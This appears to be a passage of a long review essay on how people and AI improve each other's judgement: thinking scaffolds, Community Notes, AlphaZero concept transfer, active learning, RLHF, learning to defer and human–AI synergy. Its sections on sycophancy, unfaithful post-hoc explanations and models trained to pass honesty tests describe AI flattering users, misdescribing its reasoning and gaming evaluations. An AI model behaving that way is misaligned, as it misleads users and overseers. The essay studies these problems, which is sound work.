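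Language models have improved considerably since then, and a current one might write a better advertisement than the experts would on their own. Its users would probably still anchor on the draft, but anchoring does less harm when the draft is good. Clicks are also a narrow measure of quality, because they measure how well an advertisement attracts attention. A sounding board that increased clicks by encouraging exaggeration would count as a success.

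*Metacognitive Scaffolds Create Productive Friction for AI-Assisted Knowledge Work* (October 2026) reports a larger experiment on making people think before they get a draft. When the user makes a request, the program responds with controls for specifying the goal and splitting up the task before it writes anything. In the experiment, 297 knowledge workers each wrote two briefs. A randomly assigned group had the controls for the first brief and nobody had them for the second, so the researchers could see whether any benefit lasted once the controls were gone. A recall test followed three days later. The controls improved the quality of the writing, and people who had used them also changed how they prompted the AI. This is much better evidence than a questionnaire, because the researchers assessed the work itself and the sample was more than ten times the size of the one in the provocations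 study.

AI tools may also help people spot errors by asking questions. *Thinking Is Not Writing* (2026) cites an experiment in which people identified logically flawed statements more accurately when the AI phrased its feedback as questions than when it explained the flaw directly. This may be because a question makes readers look for the flaw, whereas they can accept an explanation without reading it. But improving an essay takes more than judging a single statement, since a student can answer well in the chat and leave the essay unchanged. MAIKE, the writing tutor described in the paper, therefore picks an issue in the draft, adapts its questions to the student's replies, and then helps the student turn the reasoning into a revision.

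All these tools require more effort from users than a tool that writes the text for them. Microsoft's researchers acknowledge that too much friction frustrates people and too little has no effect. Participants in an experiment have to use the version they are given, but someone with a deadline at work can open another window and ask a chatbot for the finished text.

### Forecasts, fact-checks and group decisions

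Other researchers want to use AI to improve what whole groups believe and decide. This work is often called "AI for epistemics", where epistemics means how people form beliefs and judge evidence. The Future of Life Foundation's *Fellowship on AI for Human Reasoning* paid participants $25,000 to $50,000 each to work on prototypes for 12 weeks in the summer and autumn of 2025. The foundation worried that leaders would misunderstand fast changes in AI or fail to coordinate, and hoped better tools could prevent serious errors of judgement and defuse races between competitors. According to Forethought, several of the projects continued after the fellowship.

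*Design sketches for a more sensible world* (Cotton-Barratt, 2026) groups the possible tools into those for shared beliefs, personal decisions, strategic awareness, coordination and assurance. Most are still proposals, but the social network X already uses a fact-checking tool called Community Notes. Users write notes that correct a post or add context, other users rate them, and X displays a note if raters with different views find it helpful.

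A simple average of the ratings would favour whichever side had more raters. *Scaling human judgment in Community Notes* (2025) explains how the system avoids this. In its basic form, it models each rating as

rating = *μ* + *i*ᵤ + *i*ₙ + *f*ᵤ × *f*ₙ

Here *μ* is the overall average, *i*ᵤ is how readily the user rates notes as helpful, and *f*ᵤ × *f*ₙ is how well the user's viewpoint matches the note's slant. The note's helpfulness score is *i*ₙ. The system infers viewpoints from the pattern of ratings, without asking users about their politics.

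Suppose 90 raters with viewpoint +1 call a note helpful (a rating of 1), and 10 raters with viewpoint −1 call it unhelpful (0). The average rating is 0.9. If *μ* and *i*ᵤ are zero, fitting these ratings requires *i*ₙ + *f*ₙ = 1 and *i*ₙ − *f*ₙ = 0, so the helpfulness score, *i*ₙ, is only 0.5. A note that both groups found helpful would score 1. The real calculation is more complicated, but it also counts agreement within one camp as slant.

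Bots began writing some of these notes in 2025, and human raters still decide which ones appear. A bot can write a note before a false claim has spread, which volunteers often can't. Forethought would like to extend such notes to the whole internet and estimates that an AI-written note would cost one to ten cents per post. To save more time, it suggests displaying notes as soon as a classifier predicts that a broad range of readers will approve, then checking the prediction against real reactions. Until those reactions came in, readers would rely on a model's prediction of what people like them would accept. Even real ratings measure agreement across viewpoints, so a note that both sides approve could still be wrong.

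Forethought also proposes rhetoric highlighting, which would underline loaded language, selective quotation and misrepresented sources as people read. If the tool called a language model five times for every sentence, an hour's reading would use about three million tokens (the word fragments that models process) and cost at least a dollar, possibly over a hundred, at late-2025 prices. Forethought therefore expects the first users to be people who read high-stakes documents, such as peer reviewers and legislative staff.

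Reliability tracking would collect a public figure's past statements and check whether the facts were right, the promises were kept and the predictions came true. The Brier score is a common way to grade predictions that include a probability. It is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome (1 if the event occurred, 0 if not). A pundit who gives an event an 80% chance scores (1 − 0.8)² = 0.04 if it happens and 0.64 if it doesn't, and lower is better. Over many forecasts, people get the best score by stating what they believe. Most pundits are less precise, so Forethought suggests averaging over the plausible meanings of a vague claim. It also expects people to delete old predictions or make only boring ones, and would track both.

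Deliberation and negotiation are harder to score because the participants may disagree about what a good outcome is. At a hackathon that Elicit co-hosted, one team designed a platform where language models join a discussion as extra participants, make suggestions and vote on them. The models could suggest a compromise that nobody in the room had thought of, but a vote among simulated people is not evidence that real people would agree. A useful trial would have to check whether the real parties still supported the outcome some time later.

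### Learning what a machine knows

In some fields AI outperforms every human expert, and people could perhaps learn from how it does so. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) tried this with chess in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*. AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, learned the game by playing against itself, without human games to imitate. It combines a neural network, which evaluates positions and proposes moves, with a search through possible continuations.

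The researchers looked for concepts in the network's internal activity, the list of numbers *z* that it computes for each position. They took a line of play that AlphaZero preferred (+) and a worse line from the same search (−), and looked for a direction *v* along which the preferred line scored at least as high at every step *t*:

minimise ‖*v*‖₁ subject to *v* · *z*ₜ⁺ ≥ *v* · *z*ₜ⁻ for every *t*

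The norm ‖*v*‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the entries in *v*. Minimizing it sets most entries to zero, so the concept contains as little as possible beyond what explains the choice. Other positions where the same *v* separates the good line from the bad one become puzzles that illustrate the concept.

Most of the directions were useless for teaching. To test each concept, Schut and colleagues took an earlier version of AlphaZero that rarely chose the right move in the concept's puzzles, trained it on some of them and tested it on the rest. They also trained it on random positions from AlphaZero's games, to check that the concept's own puzzles taught it more. This test eliminated 97.6% of the concepts. They then removed 27.1% of the remainder because human games could account for those concepts about as well as AlphaZero's could. Fewer than 2% of the concepts survived both steps.

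Four grandmasters, all current or former holders of world championship titles, then tried to learn 13 of the concepts. They solved puzzles unaided, studied AlphaZero's solutions to them, and finally solved new puzzles on the same concepts. Nobody named or explained the concepts to them.

In one puzzle, a grandmaster developed the bishop to e3, a natural square. AlphaZero first put it on g5, provoking Black into advancing a pawn, and then retreated it to e3. This appeared to waste a move, but the pawn advance weakened the black king's position, and several moves later White could give up the queen for a knight and a bishop and still stand better. The same sacrifice would have lost if the pawn had not moved. On this concept, the grandmaster went from solving none of four puzzles to solving two of four.

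All four players improved.

| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

In total, they solved 13 of 52 puzzles (25%) before and 24 of 51 (47%) after. Scores rose on eight concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two. The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept. Schut and colleagues report a standard error of 0.12, which looks too small, because results this mixed imply a standard error of at least 0.3 if each concept counts as one observation. The gain would still be more than twice its standard error, so it is unlikely to be pure chance.

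It is less clear whether the grandmasters learned the specific concepts or simply realised that the answers in this study tended to be odd-looking quiet moves. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but reply that players at this level look for unusual ideas anyway. A control group studying AlphaZero's solutions to random positions, as the student network did, could have settled the question, but the human experiment had none.

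Even so, this experiment, unlike most of the others, tested people without the AI's help. Any gain the grandmasters made on the final puzzles was therefore in their own play, which Salomon and colleagues call an effect *of* the technology. Answers counted as correct if they agreed with AlphaZero, which is a reasonable standard in chess because the program is so much stronger than any person. In medicine or economics, a student who came to agree with an AI might just have learned its mistakes.

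The method also left the grandmasters to work out the ideas from examples. A language model could explain itself in conversation. *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (2025) proposes that the model should keep track of what the user has understood and offer clarifications without being asked. But a model's explanation may not describe what happened inside the model. Microsoft's researchers call plausible justifications that a model produces afterwards "exoplanations". AlphaZero's solutions, by contrast, came from the search that chose the moves.

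### Errors the user cannot see

A tool that shapes how people think can also pass its mistakes on to them. Carter and Nielsen describe a control for adding a smile to a face, built like the one for making fonts bold. It also made faces look more feminine, because more women than men were smiling in the training pictures. Developers can often correct such a bias once someone notices it, but Carter and Nielsen saw no way to guarantee that an audit would find every one. A designer who had learned to think with the control might mistake the association for a fact about smiles.

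AI tools can influence people so mildly that nobody would object to any single suggestion. Microsoft researchers studied 12 programmers using GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant, and found that the programmers gave parts of their programs more predictable names when Copilot's suggestions were visible, even when they had to type every name themselves. Tools that question the user can also steer people through which assumptions they challenge. For example, a fact-checker that was slightly harsher on one political party could mislead readers about which party lies more, even if every note was accurate.

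Forethought proposes public tests of models' "epistemic virtue". In a flip test, evaluators give a model two versions of a scenario that differ only in whose side someone is on. They might ask it to judge a safety incident at its own developer, then an identical one at a competitor. A consistent difference in the verdicts would indicate bias. Tests for sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, would vary the user's apparent opinion instead. Other tests would check whether events the model calls 70% likely happen about 70% of the time, and whether a careful reader could take any of its statements to mean something false.

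Such scores could help people choose a model, and developers could use them in training. But training for a high score may teach a model to pass the test without making it more honest elsewhere, so Forethought recommends changing the tests from time to time. Flip tests reveal bias only in the respects that an evaluator thought to vary, a limitation Carter and Nielsen also saw in audits.

Users would also have to believe the results. In a discussion on Forethought's newsletter, one reader predicted that half the public would consider even a perfectly fair model left-wing and the other half right-wing. The reader suggested building a separate model for these tools and publishing all its training data. Critics could then trace a suspected bias to its source, but only after noticing it in the model's answers.

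## How does human judgement strengthen AI systems?

People can strengthen an AI system by labelling examples, comparing its outputs, taking over cases it handles badly, or writing down what good work looks like. Because their time is expensive, much of the research aims to get more improvement from fewer judgements.

### Choosing which examples to label

Labelling training data can be slow. *Active Learning Literature Survey* (Settles, 2009) reports that a trained linguist needs about ten minutes to mark the words in one minute of recorded speech, and nearly seven hours to mark the individual sounds. Active learning reduces this work by letting the program choose which examples people label. The program trains on a small labelled set, predicts labels for a large pool of unlabelled examples, and sends a person the ones whose labels should help it most. It then retrains with the new labels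 included.

The simplest way to choose is uncertainty sampling, which picks the example with the highest entropy:

*H* = −Σ *p*ᵢ log₂ *p*ᵢ

Here *p*ᵢ is the probability that the model gives to label *i*. With two possible labels, entropy is 0 bits when the model gives one of them a probability of 100%, and 1 bit when it gives each 50%. Suppose a spam filter has three unlabelled emails to choose from:

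| Email | Probability of spam | Probability of not spam | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.29 bits |
| B | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.88 bits |
| C | 0.52 | 0.48 | 1.00 bits |

The filter asks about C. A label for A would probably just confirm its prediction.

Settles demonstrates the potential gain with 400 artificial data points in two groups. A classifier trained on 30 randomly chosen labelled points was right 70% of the time, while one that chose which 30 points to have labelled was right 90% of the time. The gain was smaller on the real task of telling online posts about baseball from posts about hockey, where 30 labels gave 73% accuracy with random choice and 81% with uncertainty sampling.

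Uncertainty sampling can waste questions on outliers. A garbled email in a mixture of languages might have high entropy, but its label would reveal little about any other email. One remedy is to multiply each example's uncertainty by its average similarity to the rest of the pool. Programs that generate their own examples can do even worse. Settles describes a 1992 experiment in which people were asked to label images that a neural network had generated while learning to read handwriting. Many of the images contained no recognisable character.

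Google has used active learning to teach language models to spot clickbait advertisements. *Achieving 10,000x training data reduction with high-fidelity labels* (Krause and Chang, 2025) describes the process. A model first gives the advertisements rough labels. A program then groups similar advertisements, finds close neighbours with different labels, and sends those pairs to experts. The researchers measured the models' agreement with experts using Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. When trained on about 100,000 labels from crowdworkers, the larger of two models scored 0.36 on an easier task and 0.23 on a harder one. When trained on 250 to 450 expert-labelled examples instead, it scored 0.56 and 0.38. The smaller model's scores hardly changed.

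This is a reduction of a few hundred times. The 10,000 in the title refers to larger models that Google uses in production. Much of the gain could have come from better labels and a better balance of examples, rather than from how the examples were chosen. The crowdworkers' labels agreed only moderately with the experts' (0.59 and 0.41), and about 5% of the crowdworkers' examples were clickbait or similar, compared with 40% of the experts'. Krause and Chang say the method reliably beats crowdsourcing only if the experts agree with one another at a kappa above 0.8.

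### Learning from comparisons

Labels work when each example has a right answer that a person can state. For many tasks, people can recognise good behaviour but can't define or demonstrate it. Nobody has a formula for a graceful backflip, and steering a simulated robot through one by hand is very difficult.

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, taught a simulated robot to do backflips by comparing pairs of video clips, each one or two seconds long. They used reinforcement learning, in which a program tries out actions and adjusts its behaviour to earn more of a numerical reward. Usually a programmer writes the rule for the reward, but here the system learned it through three processes that ran side by side:

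1. The agent acts, and adjusts its behaviour to increase its predicted reward.
2. People watch pairs of clips of the agent and choose the better one.
3. A second neural network, the reward model, learns to predict people's choices and supplies the predicted reward.

The reward model gives each clip *a* a score *r*(*a*). A formula from 1952, the Bradley-Terry model, converts the difference between two scores into a probability:

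P(*a* preferred to *b*) = sigmoid(*r*(*a*) − *r*(*b*)), where sigmoid(*x*) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

If *r*(*a*) is 2 and *r*(*b*) is 1, the model predicts that a person will choose *a* with probability sigmoid(1), or 73%. If the person chooses *b*, training lowers *r*(*a*) and raises *r*(*b*). As with chess ratings, only the difference between scores matters, so adding 10 to every score would not change the prediction.

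Christiano and colleagues also assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time, which lowers the prediction in this example to 0.9 × 73% + 5%, or about 71%. Without this assumption, one careless click on an obvious pair could distort the scores badly.

The backflip took 900 comparisons and less than an hour of the researchers' time. On eight standard robotics tasks, 700 comparisons were enough to nearly match an agent that received the true reward. Results on seven Atari games were more mixed, even with 5,500 comparisons, and the agent never got past the first level of Q*bert. Still, people judged less than 1% of what the agents did. Christiano and colleagues estimated that 5,000 comparisons would cost about $36 at the US minimum wage, compared with $25 for computing.

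People had to keep judging the agents' behaviour throughout training. When the researchers collected all the comparisons at the start, one agent learned to avoid losing points in Pong but not to score, which led to extremely long rallies. The reward model had been trained only on early, clumsy play and scored anything else inaccurately.

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI applied the method to its language model GPT-3 to produce InstructGPT. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, who first wrote example answers for the system to imitate. They then ranked between four and nine of the system's answers to each prompt. Ranking was an efficient way to collect comparisons, because a ranking of nine answers contains 36 pairwise comparisons. The contractors' example answers covered about 13,000 prompts, and the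 rankings covered about 33,000.

After training a reward model on the rankings, Ouyang and colleagues adjusted the language model to make the following quantity as large as possible on average:

*r*(*x*, *y*) − *β* log[*π*(*y*|*x*) / *π*₀(*y*|*x*)]

Here *r*(*x*, *y*) is the reward for answer *y* to prompt *x*, *π* is the probability that the new model gives this answer, and *π*₀ is the probability that the model gave it before this stage. The second term penalises drift from the earlier model. Without it, the new model tends to learn answers that the reward model scores too highly, because the reward model is reliable only for answers similar to those that people have compared.

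Suppose the earlier model gives answer *a* 20% of the time and answer *b* 80%, and the reward for *a* is 1 point higher. The best solution multiplies the odds of *a* against *b* by e^(1/*β*). With *β* = 1, the new model gives *a* about 40% of the time, and with *β* = 0.2, about 97%. Without any penalty, it would always give *a*, however small the difference in reward.

InstructGPT was trained using a few tens of thousands of human judgements. Contractors preferred its answers to those of a GPT-3 model of the same size 85% of the time, or 71% when GPT-3's prompt included examples to help it follow instructions. They even preferred a version of InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts) to a GPT-3 with 175 billion, so for them, training on human judgements improved the answers more than a hundredfold increase in size did.

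However, the contractors agreed with one another only about 73% of the time, and the reward model predicted their choices about as often. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that the method fits a model to the preferences of a particular group, mostly their contractors and themselves, rather than to human values in general.

### Learning when to hand over

A system can also benefit from human judgement by leaving some cases to people. The simplest rule is to refer every case where the system has low confidence, as in the breast screening workflow that Leibig and colleagues simulated. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017), in *Predict Responsibly*, point out that this rule ignores how good the person is at the task. For example, a skin cancer program that often misses melanomas without pigment should refer possible cases of them to a doctor, unless the doctor is even worse at recognising them. If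 the doctor is excellent at diagnosing some disease, the program should refer possible cases of it even when its own confidence is fairly high.

They call the alternative learning to defer. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, show that the most accurate system hands over case *x* when

highest P(label | *x*) ≤ P(person is right | *x*)

Whichever of the classifier and the doctor is more likely to be right should decide a case. If the classifier gives its best label a probability of 70% and doctors are right about similar cases 60% of the time, the classifier should decide, but if the figures are 90% and 97%, the doctor should. This rule assumes that the doctor's time costs nothing, but a designer can add that cost.

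Mozannar and Sontag learn both probabilities by adding "defer" to the classifier's list of possible labels. Training rewards the classifier for choosing the correct label, and also for deferring if the person got that case right. One network learns both the task and the person's strengths. This helps most when the network is too small or has too little data to learn everything, because it can concentrate on the cases the person gets wrong.

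Mozannar and Sontag tested a system that sorts small photographs into ten categories, with a classifier labelling some images and passing the rest to an average person simulated from crowdworkers' answers. The simulated person alone was right 95.2% of the time, and the combined system was right 96.3% of the time. The classifier labelled 52% of the images and got 99.2% of those right, which implies that the person got about 93% of the rest right. But Mozannar and Sontag note that a fully tuned network of the same type can reach 96.2% alone, so adding the person improved very little on what the best machine could already do.

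Higher accuracy can also hide unequal treatment. In another experiment, a classifier's rate of wrongly flagging harmless tweets as offensive was 23 percentage points higher for tweets in African-American English. The gap was only 3 points for a simulated moderator, but it grew to 45 points when the system gave each tweet to whichever of the two was more confident.

Real experts are harder to work with than simulated ones. *Who Should Predict?* (2023) notes that the training data are expensive because every case needs both the expert's answer and the correct one. An expert's accuracy can also change. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) gives the example of a radiologist who becomes less accurate over the working day, and proposes a system that tracks the expert's recent performance and adjusts how much it hands over. Software would then constantly estimate how tired the radiologist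 is and take work away accordingly.

Handing over the whole case may also waste the machine's information. *To Ask or Not to Ask* (2025) considers a machine that has a patient's vital signs and a doctor who can ask about the patient's history. Suppose a drug helps only patients who have exactly one of two conditions, and each condition independently affects half of all patients. The machine can detect one condition and the doctor the other. Neither alone can predict better than a coin toss whether the drug will help, so choosing which of them decides doesn't improve accuracy. If the doctor tells the machine what they found, the two together can get every case right.

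### Demonstrations, rubrics and principles

A comparison of two answers conveys very little, since it shows which is better but not why. An expert can convey much more by writing a full answer for the model to imitate, but this takes longer, and imitation alone does little to help the model surpass the expert.

In mathematics and programming, developers can often avoid both. A program checks whether the final answer matches the known one, or whether the code passes a set of tests, and gives a reward of 1 or 0. AI researchers call this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. It needs no human judgement of individual answers, so a model can practise on as many problems as the developer can supply. But as *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) points out, the method depends on a verifiable right answer, which a legal memo or a piece of medical advice usually lacks.

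For such tasks, experts can write a rubric, a list of criteria with weights. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) turns the list into a reward:

reward = Σ *w*ⱼ*c*ⱼ / Σ *w*ⱼ

Here *c*ⱼ is 1 if the answer meets criterion *j* and 0 otherwise, and *w*ⱼ is the criterion's weight. A doctor might give 5 points for telling a patient with chest pain to call an ambulance, 3 for asking about medication and 1 for plain language. An answer that meets only the first and last criteria earns 6/9, or 0.67. A checkable reward is a rubric with a single criterion. The doctor writes the rubric once, and a language model can then apply it to thousands of answers.

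Rubrics are also useful for problems with right answers. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes rubrics that penalise faulty steps in a mathematical argument, which a simple check of the final answer would miss. It also cites an experiment in which combining checkable rewards for closed problems with rubrics for open-ended ones worked better than using either alone. Experts are therefore still needed, though automatic checking has moved their work towards tasks where no program can recognise a good answer.

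Companies now recruit experts for this on a large scale. Bloomberg's *The New White-Collar Gig Economy* (2025) reports that firms such as Mercor, Surge AI, Scale AI and Turing hire bankers, lawyers, engineers and doctors to help AI laboratories, sometimes for hundreds of dollars an hour. Advisor Perspectives' *Some AI Gig Workers Make $1,000 an Hour. Can That Last?* (2026) compares the contractors who write rubrics to people designing a bar exam. Mercor's clients include OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, according to Moneywise's *‘Workers are treated like cattle’*. The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026) reports that by August 2026 Mercor was paying 30,000 contractors a total of more than $4 million a day. That averages about $133 each a day, so either the highest rates are rare or most contractors work only a few hours.

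Developers can economise further by writing general principles and letting AI apply them. *Constitutional AI* (2022) describes how researchers at Anthropic trained an assistant to avoid harmful answers without any human labels for harm. They gave a language model a short list of principles, the constitution, and used it in two stages:

1. The model answers a harmful request, criticises its own answer in the light of a principle, and rewrites it. It then trains on the rewritten answers.
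2. The model compares pairs of answers according to the principles. Its choices train the reward model, in place of people's choices.

People still supplied the comparisons for helpfulness, so AI feedback replaced only part of the human labelling. The researchers wanted to find out whether AI could help supervise other AI. They also wanted the rules to be visible as a short list of principles, because nobody can work them out by reading tens of thousands of comparisons. When a developer changes the rules, the AI can produce new comparisons without another round of hiring.

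An AI that applies a written principle has to interpret it in cases the author didn't foresee. If 40 contractors misread an instruction in different ways, their mistakes partly cancel out, but a single model that misreads a principle is likely to repeat the mistake in every comparison it makes.

### How raters' errors get into the model

A reward model learns what raters choose, even when they choose badly. Sycophancy is the standard example. A rater may, perhaps without noticing, prefer an answer that agrees with them over a correct one that doesn't, and training can turn this slight preference into a strong tendency to agree with users.

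Suppose raters choose a flattering but wrong answer over a correct one 55% of the time. The Bradley-Terry formula then gives the flattering answer a reward about 0.2 points higher. If the earlier model gave both answers equally often and *β* is 0.1, the odds of flattery rise by a factor of e², or about 7.4. The new model therefore flatters the user 88% of the time, although raters chose the flattering answer only 55% of the time.

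*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) analyses this mechanism mathematically for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). According to the paper, training increases agreement if the agreeable answers the model gave before training tend to earn higher rewards than its other answers. The paper also cites a 2025 OpenAI report that blamed a model's worsened behaviour on giving too much weight to users' short-term preferences.

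The mechanism is sound, but recent studies suggest that it explains less of the sycophancy in models than researchers had thought. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) re-examined three collections of human comparisons. Preferred answers were somewhat more validating on average, but there were many ties. The preference was often strongest where agreeing with the user was appropriate, and raters are right to favour agreement with true statements.

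*Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) measured sycophancy at each stage of training in two open models, SmolLM3 and Tülu 3. One test counted how often a model gave up a correct answer under pressure from the user. Most of the increase in this behaviour came before either model was trained on comparisons between answers. In Tülu 3 it came mainly from training the model to imitate example answers. Training on comparisons then added 7.2 percentage points in Tülu 3 and nothing in SmolLM3. These results may not apply to commercial models, whose developers can train much harder on users' ratings, but the study suggests that developers should check the example answers for sycophancy as well as the comparisons.

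Removing the flattering examples may not be enough either. In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026), researchers trained models on comparisons in which agreement with the user was rare and slightly less common in the preferred answers (5.9%) than in the rejected ones (6.4%). Some of the models became sycophantic anyway. They conclude that the signal is spread thinly across the data, so a person reading the comparisons would find nothing obvious to delete.

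Developers often check quality by asking several people to judge the same item. This works if their errors are independent, in which case a majority of five raters who are each wrong 20% of the time is wrong only about 6% of the time. But *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) argues that raters who share working conditions can share errors. For example, if everyone is tired and in a hurry, they may all choose the answer that looks more confident. The majority would then be wrong as often as each individual, and the high agreement would make the data look excellent.

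Raters may make their most serious errors when an answer is too long or too technical for any of them to judge. Researchers hope to help them with AI critics, debates between models, and iterated amplification, which splits hard questions into easier ones.

### The model keeps the gain

An AI system keeps what it learned from people's judgements, so its developer can provide it to millions of users without involving those people again. If the system succeeds, the developer therefore needs them less.

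Miao and Liu (2022), in *Rethinking human-in-the-loop for artificial augmented intelligence*, explicitly aim to reduce the amount of labelling people do. Their system identifies animals in photographs from automatic cameras in Mozambique. It keeps its own label if its confidence is high, otherwise sends the photograph to a person, and trains on both kinds of label. Its confidence was high for 72.2% of a new batch of photographs, so people had to label only the rest. Miao and Liu regard this as people and machines augmenting each other, and they expect people's share of the labelling to fall as the model improves.

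The confident labels matched the human ones 90.2% of the time. Wildlife experts found that many of the mismatches were mistakes by the students and volunteers who had labelled the photographs. But the system also gave confident labels to about 17% of the animals from species it had not been trained on, and those labels must all have been wrong. Because the system trains on its confident labels, it could learn these mistakes, and nobody would be checking those photographs.

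AI can also take over the labelling. FutureSearch's *Replacing human data labeling with LLMs in active learning* describes a test in which a classifier selected the 20 examples it was least certain about in each round, and a language model labelled them instead of a person. Active learning was first used to make the best use of scarce human labels, but here it reduces the cost of labelling with a language model.

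So far, total demand for human judgement has continued to grow. The Information's *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows* reports that Mercor intends to open an office in Asia to win more clients, including Chinese developers. As models master one kind of task, developers pay for help with harder ones, so the industry can grow even as it stops needing particular groups of workers. An article from The Verge and New York Magazine, quoted in beSpacific's *Laid-off lawyers, history PhDs, scientists now part of a miserable gig economy*, describes Katya, a former freelance journalist who moved into content marketing and found that AI had automated much of the work. She then answered an advertisement for copywriting jobs at $45 an hour, which led to work training AI.

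## When do people and AI together outperform the better of the two?

On average, people and AI together do worse than the better of the two alone, but sometimes they do better. This is most common when the person alone outperforms the AI, and it depends on how well a person or formula decides whose answer to trust.

### What 106 experiments found

For their 2024 meta-analysis, a statistical summary of many studies, Vaccaro and colleagues looked for experiments from January 2020 to June 2023 that measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together. Of 5,126 papers, 74 qualified. They contained 106 experiments, which yielded 370 effect sizes because many tested several versions of a tool or measured several outcomes.

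To compare results on different scales, they used Hedges' *g*, the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation, with a slight correction for small samples. On a test with a standard deviation of 10 points, a *g* of −0.23 is a shortfall of 2.3 points.

| Measure | Average *g* | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Augmentation effect, all experiments | 0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
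| Synergy, all experiments | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| Synergy, decision tasks | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| Synergy, creation tasks | 0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |
| Synergy where the person was better alone | 0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| Synergy where the AI was better alone | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

In a decision task, people choose from a fixed set of options, and in a creation task they produce something open-ended, such as a text or a picture. The experiments show better results for creation tasks than for decision tasks. They don't establish that people and AI achieve synergy when they create things, because only 34 effect sizes came from creation tasks and the interval includes zero. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that creative work contains routine parts that a person can leave to the AI. In most of the decision tasks, by contrast, the person and the AI each made the whole decision, and the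 person then chose between the two answers.

The last two rows of the table show the largest difference. One experiment in the collection illustrates it well, because it used the same interface and an equally accurate AI for different tasks:

| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Together | Augmentation effect | Synergy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% | +14 | −4 |
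| Identifying birds in photographs | 81% | 73% | 90% | +9 | +9 |

If people had followed the AI on a random 78% of the reviews and their own judgement on the rest, they would also have scored 69%. They may have chosen more carefully, but the score isn't evidence that they did. On the bird photographs, choosing at random between their own answers and the AI's could only have produced a score between 73% and 81%. To reach 90%, people must have recognised many of the cases in which the AI was wrong and many in which they were wrong themselves.

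In principle, a person and the AI together could have outperformed the better of the two at judging the reviews. If their mistakes were independent, at least one of them would be right in about 88% of cases. But people scored 55% when choosing between "genuine" and "fake", barely better than a coin toss, so they had little basis for deciding which of the AI's verdicts to overrule. Vaccaro and colleagues think the general pattern arises because people who are better at a task than the AI also tend to be better at judging when to rely on it.

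The averages are a poor guide to how any particular combination of people and AI will perform, because results varied far more between experiments than chance would explain. The collection also excludes tasks that neither people nor AI can do alone. Most experiments measured overall accuracy, so a person who prevented a few disastrous errors but added many trivial ones would appear to make performance worse.

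All these experiments are at least three years old, and most of them tested classifiers and other traditional AI rather than language models. The 2026 update by Vaccaro and colleagues covers only generative AI and shares almost no studies with the original. It found a similar pattern, with an average augmentation effect of 0.53 and average synergy of −0.35. The synergy figure comes from only 54 experiments and shrinks to −0.20 without the outliers.

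Two results did change in the update. Synergy was higher when the person and the AI handled different parts of the task, though only three of the earlier experiments had tested a fixed division of this kind. AI explanations were also associated with a larger augmentation effect, whereas in 2024 they had made no detectable difference. These comparisons are exploratory, and AI agents did nearly all the searching and data extraction, with the researchers checking 30 papers at each stage. The update also includes only peer-reviewed papers, which take time to appear, so it provides little evidence about the strongest models of late 2026.

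### Why radiologists gained nothing from a better AI

In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) studied how experts use advice. They asked 227 professional radiologists to estimate the probability of various conditions from the chest X-rays of past patients. In some rounds, the radiologists also saw the AI's probabilities, the patient's clinical history, or both. The AI was trained on about 224,000 X-rays and had no access to the history. Many chest conditions have no definitive test, so the researchers compared each estimate with the pooled opinion of five chest specialists. If the AI had detected something all five missed, it would have counted as wrong.

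By this standard, the AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. Its AUC was 0.85, meaning it had an 85% chance of scoring a random patient with a condition higher than a random patient without it. A formula that best combined the AI's estimates with the radiologists' unaided ones reached 0.88, so the radiologists' estimates contained information that the AI's did not.

Yet seeing the AI's estimates did not make the radiologists more accurate on average, even though their own estimates moved about 18% closer to the AI's. The clinical history did help, bringing their estimates 4% closer to the specialists' opinion.

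On average, the gains and losses cancelled out. Radiologists' estimates improved when the AI was confident that a condition was absent, and got worse when the AI was unsure. The advice also improved the estimates of radiologists who would otherwise have been unsure, but worsened the estimates of those who would have been confident that the condition was absent.

Agarwal and colleagues explain this with a model of how people update their beliefs:

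log(odds after advice) = *b* × log(AI's evidence) + *d* × log(odds before advice)

The AI's evidence is how many times more likely its output is when the condition is present than when it is absent. An ideal reasoner sets *b* and *d* to 1 and counts only evidence they don't already have. Someone with *b* greater than *d* shows automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's answer when one's own judgement or the evidence should overrule it. The radiologists instead gave the AI too little weight. They also mistakenly treated its evidence as independent of their own, although both came largely from the same X-ray.

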